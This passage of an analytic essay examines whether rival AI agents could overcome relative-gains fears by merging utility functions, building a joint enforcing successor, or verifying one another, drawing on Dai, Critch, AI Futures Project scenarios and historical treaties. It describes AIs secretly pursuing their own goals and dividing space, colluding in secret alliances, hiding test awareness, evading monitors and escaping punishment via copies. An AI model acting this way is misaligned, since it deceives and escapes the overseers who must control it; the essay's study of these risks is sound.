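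These problems largely disappear if the agents mind being behind only because they fear coercion. Once a single agent holds all the power, nobody is left to coerce anyone, so the parties can set k to zero before they add their utilities. If they care about rank itself, the relative terms are part of their goals, and they have to bargain over whether to leave them out.

### When the two agents hold different beliefs

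In Dai's second example in 2008, unlike the cases so far, the parties disagree about the facts. Two AIs find a safe with a combination lock. Each attempt costs $1, which would be worth 2 units if spent elsewhere, and the contents are worth 3 units. Each AI is 90% sure of a combination, but they favour different ones. On its own, each would try its combination, because it expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 units from doing so. An agent that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45% chance, expect only 1.35 units from either and try neither. Both AIs would therefore refuse to merge into such an agent.

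Critch showed that an efficient merged agent must instead judge A's interests by A's beliefs and B's interests by B's. In Dai's example, it would therefore try both combinations, provided that the AI with the right guess gets the contents. It must also multiply each party's weight, after each observation, by the probability that the party gave to that observation, so weight shifts over time towards the party whose beliefs predict better.

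Suppose A and B merge with equal weights, and A gives some event a 90% chance while B gives it 50%. If the event happens, the ratio of A's weight to B's becomes 0.9 to 0.5, or about 64 to 36. If it doesn't, the ratio becomes 0.1 to 0.5, or about 17 to 83. Both parties agree to this because each expects, by its own beliefs, that its weight will rise to about 60% on average.

A merged agent can in effect settle a bet between parties who hold different beliefs. In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. Alice is 90% sure the robot's sensors will show the cake as red, and Bob is 90% sure they will show it as green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it sees red and Bob the whole cake when it sees green, each expects 27. Critch showed that no robot with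 fixed weights on the two owners' current expectations can match this. When the parties share the same beliefs, they have nothing to bet on, so the weights stay fixed and Critch's result reduces to the economist John Harsanyi's utility aggregation formula.

A merger can therefore shift the parties' relative standing even if they start out equal. If B assigns 50% probability to events that A assigns 90%, and five of them happen in a row, A's weight rises from 50% to about 95%. In the cake example, fear of the other's relative gains makes such a bet more attractive. Alice expects 27 for herself and only 3 for Bob, so at k = 1 she values the bet at 27 + (27 − 3) = 51 and an equal split at 20. Bob makes the same calculation with the roles reversed, so both agree to the bet because they expect to come out ahead, although only one of them can.

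The loser may fare worse than an ordinary gambler. Suppose the parties have k = 1 and included their relative terms in the sum. If the 90% event doesn't happen, B's weight is 83%, well above 2/3, and the merged agent would give up 1 unit of B's gain to destroy anything more than 3 units of A's.

Critch's result assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Two careful agents would often treat their disagreement as evidence. If A learns that B has seen data that A has not, A should move towards B's estimate, and it might give up some weight in the joint utility function in return for the data. Bets between agents that had shared all their evidence would be small unless their original assumptions were far apart. Critch also warns that agents may misreport what they believe and want.

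A reader raised Critch's result in the discussion of Dai's 2019 post. Dai replied that if AIs can merge, they will use decision procedures that are "closed under" merging, meaning that two agents using the procedure can merge into a third that also uses it. He compared this to the existing interest in procedures that an agent would keep if it could rewrite itself. He suspected that updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a plan for every possible observation in advance and never revises it, might already be closed under merging, but said he had not spent much time on the question.

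That reply seems right about the form of the merged agent. One can describe A as sharing B's 50% estimate but caring 1.8 times as much about what follows if the event happens, and 0.2 times as much if it doesn't. This removes the difference in beliefs without changing A's choices, so the merged agent can choose its whole plan at the start with fixed weights. But the plan will still favour A if the event happens and B if it doesn't. An agent worried about its relative standing should look at how the plan treats it in each case, because the plan can include a large bet even when the weights are fixed.

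### Goals that nobody can extract

Critics of Dai's post objected that agents may be unable to add their utility functions, because an AI's goals may be buried in a neural network where nobody can write them down. Dai answered that the agents could instead isolate the parts of each network that encode its goals, and train a new system on a weighted average of the two outputs. He added that AIs with separable goals would merge, coordinate better and outcompete any AIs whose goals were too entangled to isolate.

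The second half of this answer depends on AIs with separable goals being about as capable as other AIs. Dai offered no evidence for this, saying only that he saw no reason why not. The first half leaves a practical danger. Suppose A's network gives scores between 0 and 1 in every situation the parties tested, but 50 in some strange situation they didn't test. A merged agent that searches widely for high totals may find that situation and pursue it, although neither A nor B wanted it.

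Neural networks would also make checking harder. Marcellino, in *Joey Marcellino's Shortform*, doubted that AIs could feasibly prove things about each other's source code if that code is likely to be a neural network. A commenter questioned whether the most advanced AIs would still be built that way. If they are, two agents could agree on the weights in their joint utility function and still be unable to confirm that they had built what they agreed on.

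### Arming before the weights are set

If the weights depend on who would win a conflict, each side has a reason to prepare for one before the merger. Suppose 100 units are at stake, and the fraction that serves each side's goals equals its fraction of all spending on arms. If A spends x and B spends y, A ends up with

100x/(x + y) − x.

When both have the same k and each chooses its best spending given the other's, each spends 25(1 + 2k)/(1 + k).

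| Sensitivity k | Each side spends | Each side ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 1 | 37.5 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 45 | 5 |

The two agents split the benefits equally in every row. They would also have done so without arms, and each would have had 50. Fear raises the waste because each side now arms partly to lower the other's share.

The usual reply on LessWrong is that sufficiently rational agents would skip the arms race by predicting how it would end, setting the weights accordingly, and sharing what they saved. In the example, they would agree on equal weights at once, and the most fearful agents would save the most.

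This works if the agents can agree on the prediction quickly. An agent that claims it could build a powerful weapon may have to build it to be believed, unless the other can check the claim through some form of conditional disclosure. If the talks are long, each agent can improve its position by arming in the meantime. The agents could reduce this incentive by basing the weights on what each held at some earlier date. But an agent that has since become much stronger may prefer no merger to one on the old terms.

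Setting weights by the likely outcome of a war also rewards the ability to do harm. If the paperclip AI could easily destroy half of what the other side values, an agent merged on these terms would make more paperclips than if it could not. An AI that expected to merge would then have a reason to acquire the means to do such damage.

### Building the new agent together

Even after the weights are settled, A has to be sure that the new agent is the one it agreed to. B could show A source code that differs from what B runs. Dai proposed that both sides watch the new agent being built from the beginning.

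He later sketched a simple model of this on LessWrong. Each player submits a program to a trusted construction service. If the programs are identical, the service builds one machine, and each player decides whether to transfer its resources. The machine then acts for everyone who has transferred. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players can submit a program that cooperates if both have transferred and defects otherwise. As with the mediator described earlier, a player gains nothing by holding out, so transferring is best for both at any finite k. In this model, merging allows the same outcomes as reading each other's source code, but the parties check one new machine instead of inspecting two old ones.

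A player could also transfer only part of its resources. Suppose A and B have 100 processors each and merge with equal weights, but B secretly keeps 20. The merged agent devotes 90 of its 180 processors to each side's goals. This leaves 110 processors serving B's goals and 90 serving A's.

The processors B kept back matter little if A only fears coercion, because the merged agent has nine times as many, but they matter a good deal if A cares about rank. The parties could instruct the merged agent to look for hidden processors, seize them and punish B by moving other processors from B's goals to A's. If the chance of discovery is 50%, moving 10 processors beyond an equal split would remove B's reason to cheat. If it is 10%, the merged agent would have to move 90. These numbers are the same for every k, since fear increases B's gain from cheating and its loss from punishment by the same factor.

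The hardest thing to check may be the new agent's goals. If B understands AI design much better than A, it could include a flaw that later turns the merged agent towards B's goals, and A could watch every step of the construction without recognising it. Dai's method is therefore most reassuring between agents of similar ability. A very unequal pair would need help from a third party that the weaker agent trusts, and Dai noted in 2008 that there may be no such party when only two agents are left.

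### A joint successor that enforces a deal

Agents can also stay separate and together design and build a joint successor, a new agent that carries out or enforces their agreement. The fullest description of one is fictional. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a scenario by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, follows three AIs that bargain over the resources of space. Elara-3 serves the United States and its allies. Deep-2 runs in China and Agent-4 in more than a dozen other countries, and both secretly pursue their own goals.

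Deep-2 and Agent-4 already cooperate because neither can seize power without the other. Elara-3 may soon become strong enough to defeat both of them, so mutual dependence cannot hold it to a deal. The three agree to divide space and to build a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce the division. Consensus-1's public purpose is to enforce an AI arms control treaty.

Deep-2 gets 50% of space, and Agent-4 and Elara-3 get 25% each. Elara-3's side accepts a quarter even though it would probably win an all-out conflict. In the scenario, Elara-3 wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause and prefers a smaller share to the risk of losing everything, while the other two are more willing to gamble. Leaving deaths aside, if Elara-3 had a 70% chance of winning, it should accept a quarter of space only if it valued that quarter at least 70% as much as the whole. An agent that could satisfy its main wishes with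 a quarter might plausibly value it that highly, but an agent that wanted as much space as possible would refuse. Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more computing power and the trust of a stronger government. If Agent-4 would otherwise get nothing, it should accept a share half the size of Deep-2's only if its k is at most 1.

The division is easier because the parties want different things. Agent-4 and Deep-2 care little about Earth, so they lose almost nothing by leaving it to Elara-3.

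Verification is the weakest part of the deal at first. Consensus-1 has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and the AIs estimate that it will take almost a year to make enough chips that can run nothing else. Until then, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the high-speed cables between the remaining chips, so that nobody can train a new AI on them. Inspectors stay at the open sites, and the United States uses mass surveillance to make sure that Agent-4 is not adding to its stock of biological weapons. Intelligence agencies hope to keep undeclared chips below 5% of the world's total. But the declared chips still running are only about 10% of the total, so there could be half as many undeclared chips as declared ones running, and the undeclared chips would still have their high-speed cables.

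In *AI 2027*, the group's earlier scenario, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) estimated that a hidden 5% would allow AI research at only about 5% of its former speed. They thought this might be tolerable for a short time but would eventually favour whichever side was better at smuggling and spying. The year of waiting is therefore dangerous mainly because it is long. In the 2026 scenario, the wait also throws the economy into disarray, and some people discuss leaving the treaty. The pressure eases only when tamper-resistant devices let auditors confirm what each server is doing, so that the data centres can gradually reopen.

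The new hardware changes the balance of power before the replacement is complete. In an example from Kokotajlo and colleagues, one side breaks the deal when 30% of its infrastructure already runs the new AI, so it has to fight that 30% as well as its opponent. If each side began with 100 chips, the side that broke the deal would have 70 against 130.

Unequal sides benefit too. In the earlier example, where B has 400 processors and A has 100, a fixed program had to disable 250 of B's to prevent an attack. If Consensus-1 runs on B's processors and sides with A, 100 are enough, because B then has 300 processors against 200 and only a 60% chance of winning, which is too low to make an attack worthwhile. A side that replaces its chips more slowly keeps more of its own strength, which explains why *AI 2027* has both sides replace theirs at the same pace.

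This arrangement depends on Consensus-1 having the goals the parties meant to give it. The three AIs trust it because they designed it, yet even they are only "fairly certain" that they succeeded. Many world leaders trust it wrongly because they think the treaty is much narrower than it is, can't understand the design, and see few alternatives except war. The scenario ends with China's government overthrown and its AI ally gone to space, so everyone who could not check the new agent had reason to fear a more capable partner.

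Deep-2 continues to exist beside Agent-4 with twice its share, and could threaten it if Consensus-1 ever failed. If the two had merged fully, neither would remain to threaten the other, but they would have had to combine all their goals correctly, which is probably harder than getting one agent to enforce a treaty.

Each ending of *AI 2027* resembles one of these designs. In one, Consensus-1 replaces both the American and the Chinese AI. Their governments believe it will serve both nations, but it inherits the goals of the two AIs and has no rival, much like a merged agent. In the other, as in the 2026 scenario, it enforces a treaty that secretly divides space. The stronger American AI gets most of the resources, whereas the stronger side in the 2026 scenario settles for a quarter. Kokotajlo and colleagues also say the device requires a method for giving highly advanced AIs the goals their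 designers intend. They expect co-designing a successor to be easy once such a method exists, but call it impossible today.

The deal holds in the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, but the scenario's author thinks it equally reasonable to imagine it collapsing into a world war. He says he chose the version in which it holds largely because that was easier to work out, and he notes that the verification methods work only because people invested in them beforehand. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led *AI 2027*, commented that the sequence of upheaval and grand treaty felt a bit too fast and too optimistic, and that the United States might simply have kept racing and won. The author also tried an ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it protected many nations' interests, but ran into problems with both. He was surprised that his scenario ended up so close to *AI 2027* and could not tell whether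 this reflected something real or a lack of imagination. Since he took Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*, the resemblance is weak evidence that rival AIs would choose such a device.

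## Which devices depend on the parties being AIs

European powers shared out territory to stay level with one another long before anyone built a computer. No two states, however, have built a new agent that they could be sure would enforce their deal. Balanced gains work between parties of any kind, while a joint successor seems to need parties that can write minds. The belief that AIs will cooperate where states could not rests on the devices that need this sort of ability. It can be set out as an argument:

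1. AIs can read, copy, test and rewrite one another.
2. These abilities solve the problems of private information and commitment.
3. Those two problems are what keep rivals from making deals that would benefit both.
4. AIs will therefore overcome relative-gains fears that states could not.

Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts something close to this conclusion. He expects very capable AIs with different goals to cooperate well enough to act as one, on terms that give each at least what it could have won by fighting. Dai also expects AIs to coordinate more easily and on a larger scale than people, and merger is only one of his reasons. He thinks that designers will eventually be able to explore a much wider range of minds than biological evolution did, that some of those minds will coordinate far better than people, and that competition will favour them.

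Robin Hanson found the claim implausible on its face and observed that agents with perfectly matched values can still coordinate badly. For example, in an experiment by Yadav and colleagues, ten copies of o3, all told to maximise the group's revenue, reached 17% of the best possible output.

### Can AIs read one another?

A neural network has little source code in the ordinary sense. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, which are learned in training rather than written by programmers. A rival could have all the weights and still not know what the model would do.

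Interpretability researchers try to close that gap by working out what happens inside a network. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team spent years trying to explain networks fully by breaking them into understandable parts, but has moved over the past year towards work that could help safety within 18 months. Its tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence. Google DeepMind's team had already turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025). Both teams have full access to their own company's models and strong reasons to want to understand them. A rival agent inspecting a model would probably have less access, and the model's owner might be trying to mislead the agent.

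Partial reading of a model's internal activity has improved, though. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes two modules trained together. One turns a snapshot of the activity into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activity from that description alone. Training rewards closer reconstructions, so the descriptions have to carry information about the activity. It doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, but they became more informative as training went on.

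Anthropic used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it, and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. A tool that detects this even some of the time would make tests of a rival's copy more informative.

The reading has to be more accurate when a mistake would do more harm. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, 90% accuracy was enough to deter a partner with k = 1. But suppose A would gain 2 units from a deal if B kept it and lose 100 if B betrayed it. A should then accept only if it is at least 98% sure that B will keep the deal. Imperfect tools may therefore support many small deals long before they can support disarmament.

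Developers commonly use a cheaper method, having one AI review another's actions and written reasoning, but it is becoming less effective. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, draws on the institute's tests of unreleased models and warns that several of the properties that make such review possible are weakening. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Nobody knows whether tools that look inside models will improve fast enough to make up for this.

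Two agents could avoid much of the problem by letting short, ordinary programs act for them. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment, language models wrote Python programs to play for them. If a hundred-line program controls B's processors, A needs to understand only that program. But A can't learn from it what B does with resources the program doesn't control.

### Is the model that A read the one B runs?

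Even a perfect understanding of B's model doesn't help A if B swaps that model for another. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, a prototype that applies the commit-then-prove idea to language models. A provider commits to one set of weights and can then prove, without revealing the weights, that they produced a given reply.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives figures for Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights. Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (word fragments) is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to verify. Producing proofs took about 72 times as much computing per GPU as running the model normally, and 94 times at the heaviest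 load.

Spot checks would cost less. If A demanded proofs for a random 1% of B's replies, B's computing bill would rise by about 72%. If B substituted another model in 300 replies, it would escape notice only 5% of the time. But if B needed to cheat only once, it would escape notice 99% of the time, so A would have to demand a proof for every decision that could ruin A.

FlashProve shows which model wrote a reply. It can't show what that model would write in a situation that hasn't come up, or that a rival has no second model elsewhere. FlashProve also doesn't guarantee that the paper, the computer-checked protocol and the running code agree, so cautious rivals would have to audit it themselves.

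### Copying and rewriting

Copying is the only ability in the first premise that present AI systems fully have. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run as many identical copies as they like.

Developers can change a model's behaviour with further training, but they can't be sure that a promise trained into it will hold in every situation. The ability to retrain a model also makes its promises less binding, because whoever can train a promise into the model could later remove it the same way.

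If developers could rewrite goals precisely, an agent could delete its dislike of being behind, which no government can do to itself. Suppose A and B both have k = 1 and expect a long series of deals. Half the deals would give A 2 units and B 5, and the other half would do the reverse. The side offered 2 units values the deal at −1 and refuses, so no deal is ever made. If both agents set k to zero, they would accept every deal. Both should want this change even by their original goals, because each would gain an average of 3.5 units per deal with no lasting gap between them.

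Neither agent should rewrite itself alone. If only A did, B would go on refusing the deals that favoured A, and A would be left with the deals that favoured B. They would have to rewrite themselves together, and each would have to verify that the other had done so. A binding promise to accept the whole series of deals would achieve the same thing, so rewriting is most useful when the agents cannot list their future deals in advance. Rewriting also does not address the fear of coercion, which comes from the partner's power and would return even with k set to zero.

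### What the abilities leave unsolved

Agents that solve only one of the problems of information and commitment can still fail to cooperate, but the second premise assumes that the same abilities solve both. Suppose A and B both know that B would win a fight with probability 0.8. They could avoid the damage of fighting by drawing lots for the whole prize at those odds. But if B lost the draw, it could fight anyway and would probably win. This lowers A's chance of ending up with the prize from 20% to 4%, so even with perfect information, A has no reason to take part unless something binds B to the result.

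Letting a rival read an AI can also make the rival stronger, unlike most state disclosures, such as publishing a constitution. Suppose A and B each have 100 processors, and B's software makes its processors 50% more productive. If A can read B's weights, it can run them too, so A's effective strength rises from 100 to 150 while B gains nothing. If B weighs a gap in gains as heavily as its own gains (k = 1), a deal that otherwise benefits both sides equally is worth accepting for B only if it brings B at least 50 units. A sealed box or a proof that hides the weights would avoid the transfer but show A less.

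Greater intelligence would not obviously make honesty more likely either, because a more capable agent would be better at both deceiving and detecting deception. Dai saw no reason to think that superintelligent AIs would cheat each other more successfully than people do, since they would also be better at detecting cheating. That argument is fair, but it gives no reason to expect less cheating.

The third premise doesn't address which deal the agents will choose. Two agents with perfect information and unbreakable promises can still disagree about who should get 4.6 of the 7 units, and binding promises make it easier to hold out. In the discussion of Dai's post, some people thought disputes over shares were a large obstacle to human cooperation, while Dai thought enforcement was usually the bigger one. His example was a large company, where everyone might agree to stop shirking and infighting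 if anyone could enforce the agreement. Within a company, employers and courts settle most questions of shares in advance. Rivals under anarchy have neither, so the example probably understates how hard their bargaining would be. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers catastrophic bargaining failure between AI systems a danger even if each system faithfully serves its developers.

### What people, firms and states have instead

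Most of the devices have a human version, and several of the human versions work tolerably well:

| Device | What it requires | Human version | Do AI systems in late 2026 meet the requirement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced gains | A benefit that the parties can divide and agree how to measure | Compensation in territory | Yes, as well as people do |
| Side payments | Something to transfer | American payments to Brazil over cotton | Yes, if their owners give them resources |
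| Contracts and mediators | An enforcer or a trusted third party | Courts, for people and firms | Yes, where software or their owners' courts enforce the terms |
| Verification of capabilities | Access that shows strength without exposing weak points | Treaties with inspections | Partly, since a copy may recognise a test |
| Readable code | A program that the other side understands, and proof that it is the one running | Published constitutions and laws | For short programs, but not for neural networks |
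| Binding conditional promises | Something that stops a party from going back on its word | Legal contracts and collateral | For money and some hardware, but not for a model's goals |
| Merger | Goals that the parties can combine, and a full handover of resources | Company mergers and unions of states | No |
| Joint successor | A way to give a new agent exactly the intended goals | Royal heirs and joint agencies | No |

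The devices in the first two rows do not depend on the parties being AIs. AI agents may do arithmetic faster and trade in smaller units, but a government can also offer half or pay for the difference.

A constitution is the closest thing a state has to source code, but other states can't predict its actions from the text alone. Japan's constitution, in force since 1947, renounces war. In 2014 the Japanese cabinet reinterpreted it, without changing the text, to allow Japan to help defend an ally under attack. Courts, ministers and voters decide what a constitution means in practice, so a foreign reader has to predict what all of them will do. A short program has an advantage here because its meaning is fixed on a given machine. A neural network trained on written principles is in much the same position as a state with a constitution, because others can read the principles but still have to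 predict how the network will apply them.

Company mergers avoid the hardest part of combining goals, because shareholders on both sides mostly want money. If the owners of one company receive 60% of the new shares, they have a claim on 60% of all later profits, and nobody has to weigh one side's goals against the other's. Firms can merge fairly easily because they do not live under anarchy, and courts protect that claim. The merged company must still manage people with interests of their own, a problem Dai thought AIs could escape.

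Human versions of a joint successor are looser. In 1952 France, West Germany and four other countries placed their coal and steel industries under a High Authority that could fine companies but relied on the members' legal systems to collect the fines. Royal marriage is an older method. James IV of Scotland married the English king's daughter in 1503 to seal a treaty of perpetual peace, but ten years later he invaded England and died in battle. His great-grandson James VI, already king of Scotland, inherited the English throne in 1603, so the marriage did eventually produce a joint ruler, though mostly by luck.

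### A union of two rivals

England and Scotland merged their parliaments in 1707. They had shared a monarch for a century, but a Scottish act of 1704 allowed Scotland to choose a different successor to Queen Anne. English ministers feared that a separate Scottish king would side with France, with which England was at war. England's parliament responded by threatening to shut out Scotland's main exports, so each country was under pressure from the other when they negotiated the union.

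The treaty set a weight for each side. Scotland received 45 of the 558 seats in the new House of Commons, or 8%. That was less than its share of the population, roughly a sixth, but more than the share of the land tax it would pay, about 2%, so each side could find a measure by which it had done well. England also made a side payment of £398,085, partly because Scotland was taking on a share of England's debts. Scottish merchants gained access to England's colonies, and the treaty promised to protect Scotland's courts and church.

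The union ended the rivalry that had worried the English ministers, because no separate Scottish government remained to raise an army against England or ally with France again. Two large risings followed, in 1715 and 1745, but they aimed to restore the exiled Stuart kings, who had supporters in both countries.

Scotland then could not enforce the terms of the union. In 1712 the new parliament restored the right of landowners to choose parish ministers, which many Scots considered a breach of the promise to their church. The following year, a motion in the House of Lords to dissolve the union failed by four votes. The commitment problem persisted within the merged state, because a Scottish minority of 8% could not stop the majority from changing the rules.

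An AI merger might avoid this, because fixed weights in a utility function don't depend on later votes. In 2014, almost 45% of Scottish voters voted to leave the union, 307 years after it began. A fully merged agent would have no original parties left to hold such a vote, which makes the deal more stable but a mistake in its terms much harder to correct.

### How being an AI can make cooperation harder

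Punishment works on people partly because a person has only one body, which is hard to hide from a government for long and can't be elsewhere while in prison. An AI agent can run as many copies. Suppose an agent breaks a promise and its victim has a 90% chance of finding any given copy. The agent has a 10% chance of surviving if it has one copy, but a 65% chance that at least one survives if it has ten in unrelated places. It can then start again under another name, so it may also escape the damage to its reputation.

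Collateral and limits on hardware suit AI agents better than threats against the agents themselves, because a surviving copy can do little without processors or money. Copying can also help cooperation when the copies share a goal. If they all want paperclips made and don't care which copy makes them, none has a reason to mind another's gains. But copies that each work for a different owner's profit can be rivals even if they are otherwise identical.

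AI minds could differ far more than human minds do, both in their goals and in how they reason. People from different countries still share hunger, fear of death and much else, which helps them predict one another. Two agents with unrelated designs might lack this common ground. This is probably a bigger concern for future systems than for current ones, since developers train today's language models on much the same human writing. In the games run by Yao and colleagues, similar agents came to weigh each other's payoffs almost as heavily as their own.

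A more immediate obstacle is that AI companies have commercial and security reasons to keep their models' weights from competitors, even if the AIs would be willing to share them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* starts from the fact that outsiders cannot see what happens inside such companies. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk teams, but this would not let a rival's agent read the model.

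An owner can also pass its own fears on to its agent. A company that worries about a competitor's lead may tell its agent to refuse deals that favour the competitor, and the agent will then act as though k were high even if training left k at zero. The bargain is then in effect between the two companies, with the usual difficulties of bargaining between humans.

Most methods that could let AIs trust one another would also help their owners oversee them. If agent B can prove its intentions to agent A, B's owner can probably demand the same proof. An owner who finds a channel between the agents can pretend to be one of them and ask about their plans. Rivals' AIs might still try to form a secret alliance, but this overlap makes one less likely than if trust and oversight were separate problems. It offers little protection once the AIs understand these methods much better than their owners do.

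### Agents that can change their number

Snidal's argument that relative gains matter less among many actors assumes that everyone can count the actors. In the earlier example, adding a bystander was enough to make A accept a deal that favoured B. B could create that bystander by splitting into two agents and letting one of them take the whole gain. If the two agents still share goals and resources, the deal is as dangerous to A as it was without a bystander. A therefore needs to count distinct sets of goals, however many agents claim to hold each one.

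Splitting can also distort a merger. If the merger gives every agent's goals equal weight, A can divide itself in two before merging with B, and A's goals then get two-thirds of the total weight. States have occasionally managed something similar, as when the Soviet Union entered the United Nations in 1945 with three seats because Ukraine and Belarus received their own. Weights based on resources would remove the incentive to split, as long as agents cannot hide or borrow resources.

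A merger can end the fear between two agents but create it in a third that stays out. Suppose three agents hold 10 units of power each, and an agent's chance of winning a fight equals its share of the two sides' combined power. Each has an even chance against any other. If two of them merge, the third's chance against the new agent is one in three. It may try to stop the merger, or hurry to join on poor terms. This danger can arise faster among AIs than among countries, which usually take years to unite.

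### How fast AIs might learn to coordinate

Some critics accept that AIs will eventually coordinate better than people but object to treating this as a sudden change. Human cooperation has grown over centuries as institutions improved, and AIs may continue that trend faster, with each new tool for verification or enforcement making a few more deals possible. On this view, developers should see partial successes, such as reliable contracts between AI agents, well before mergers. In *CoopEval*, language models signed good contracts at a high rate, which is consistent with this view, although those models had no reason to fear a partner getting ahead.

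There is also some reason to expect AIs of roughly human ability to be worse at this than people. Evolution selected humans heavily for skill at understanding other humans, while developers mostly select AI systems for other things, such as writing code, and may deliberately avoid training them to collude.

Dai's argument from competition has a similar gap. A mind that coordinates well gains an advantage only if its partners do their part, and a mind that takes the benefits without contributing may do better still. Biologists explain much conflict among animals this way. Dai replied that he meant cooperation with some mechanism to make it mutual. His argument therefore holds only if such a mechanism already exists, and for agents built on neural networks, the most powerful ones, merger and a joint successor, do not exist yet.

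AIs could coordinate better against outsiders and still fear one another. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European governments agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa, with no African state represented. Several of those governments went to war with each other in 1914. Rival AIs might likewise find it easier to divide what belongs to others than to agree on how much power each of them should have.

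The two sides also disagree about who should work on the problem. If AIs will solve it themselves, developers can concentrate on making each system do what its users want. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks it is unsafe to rely on AIs to solve it, and argues that developers are better placed to coordinate than the more far-sighted agents that will succeed them.
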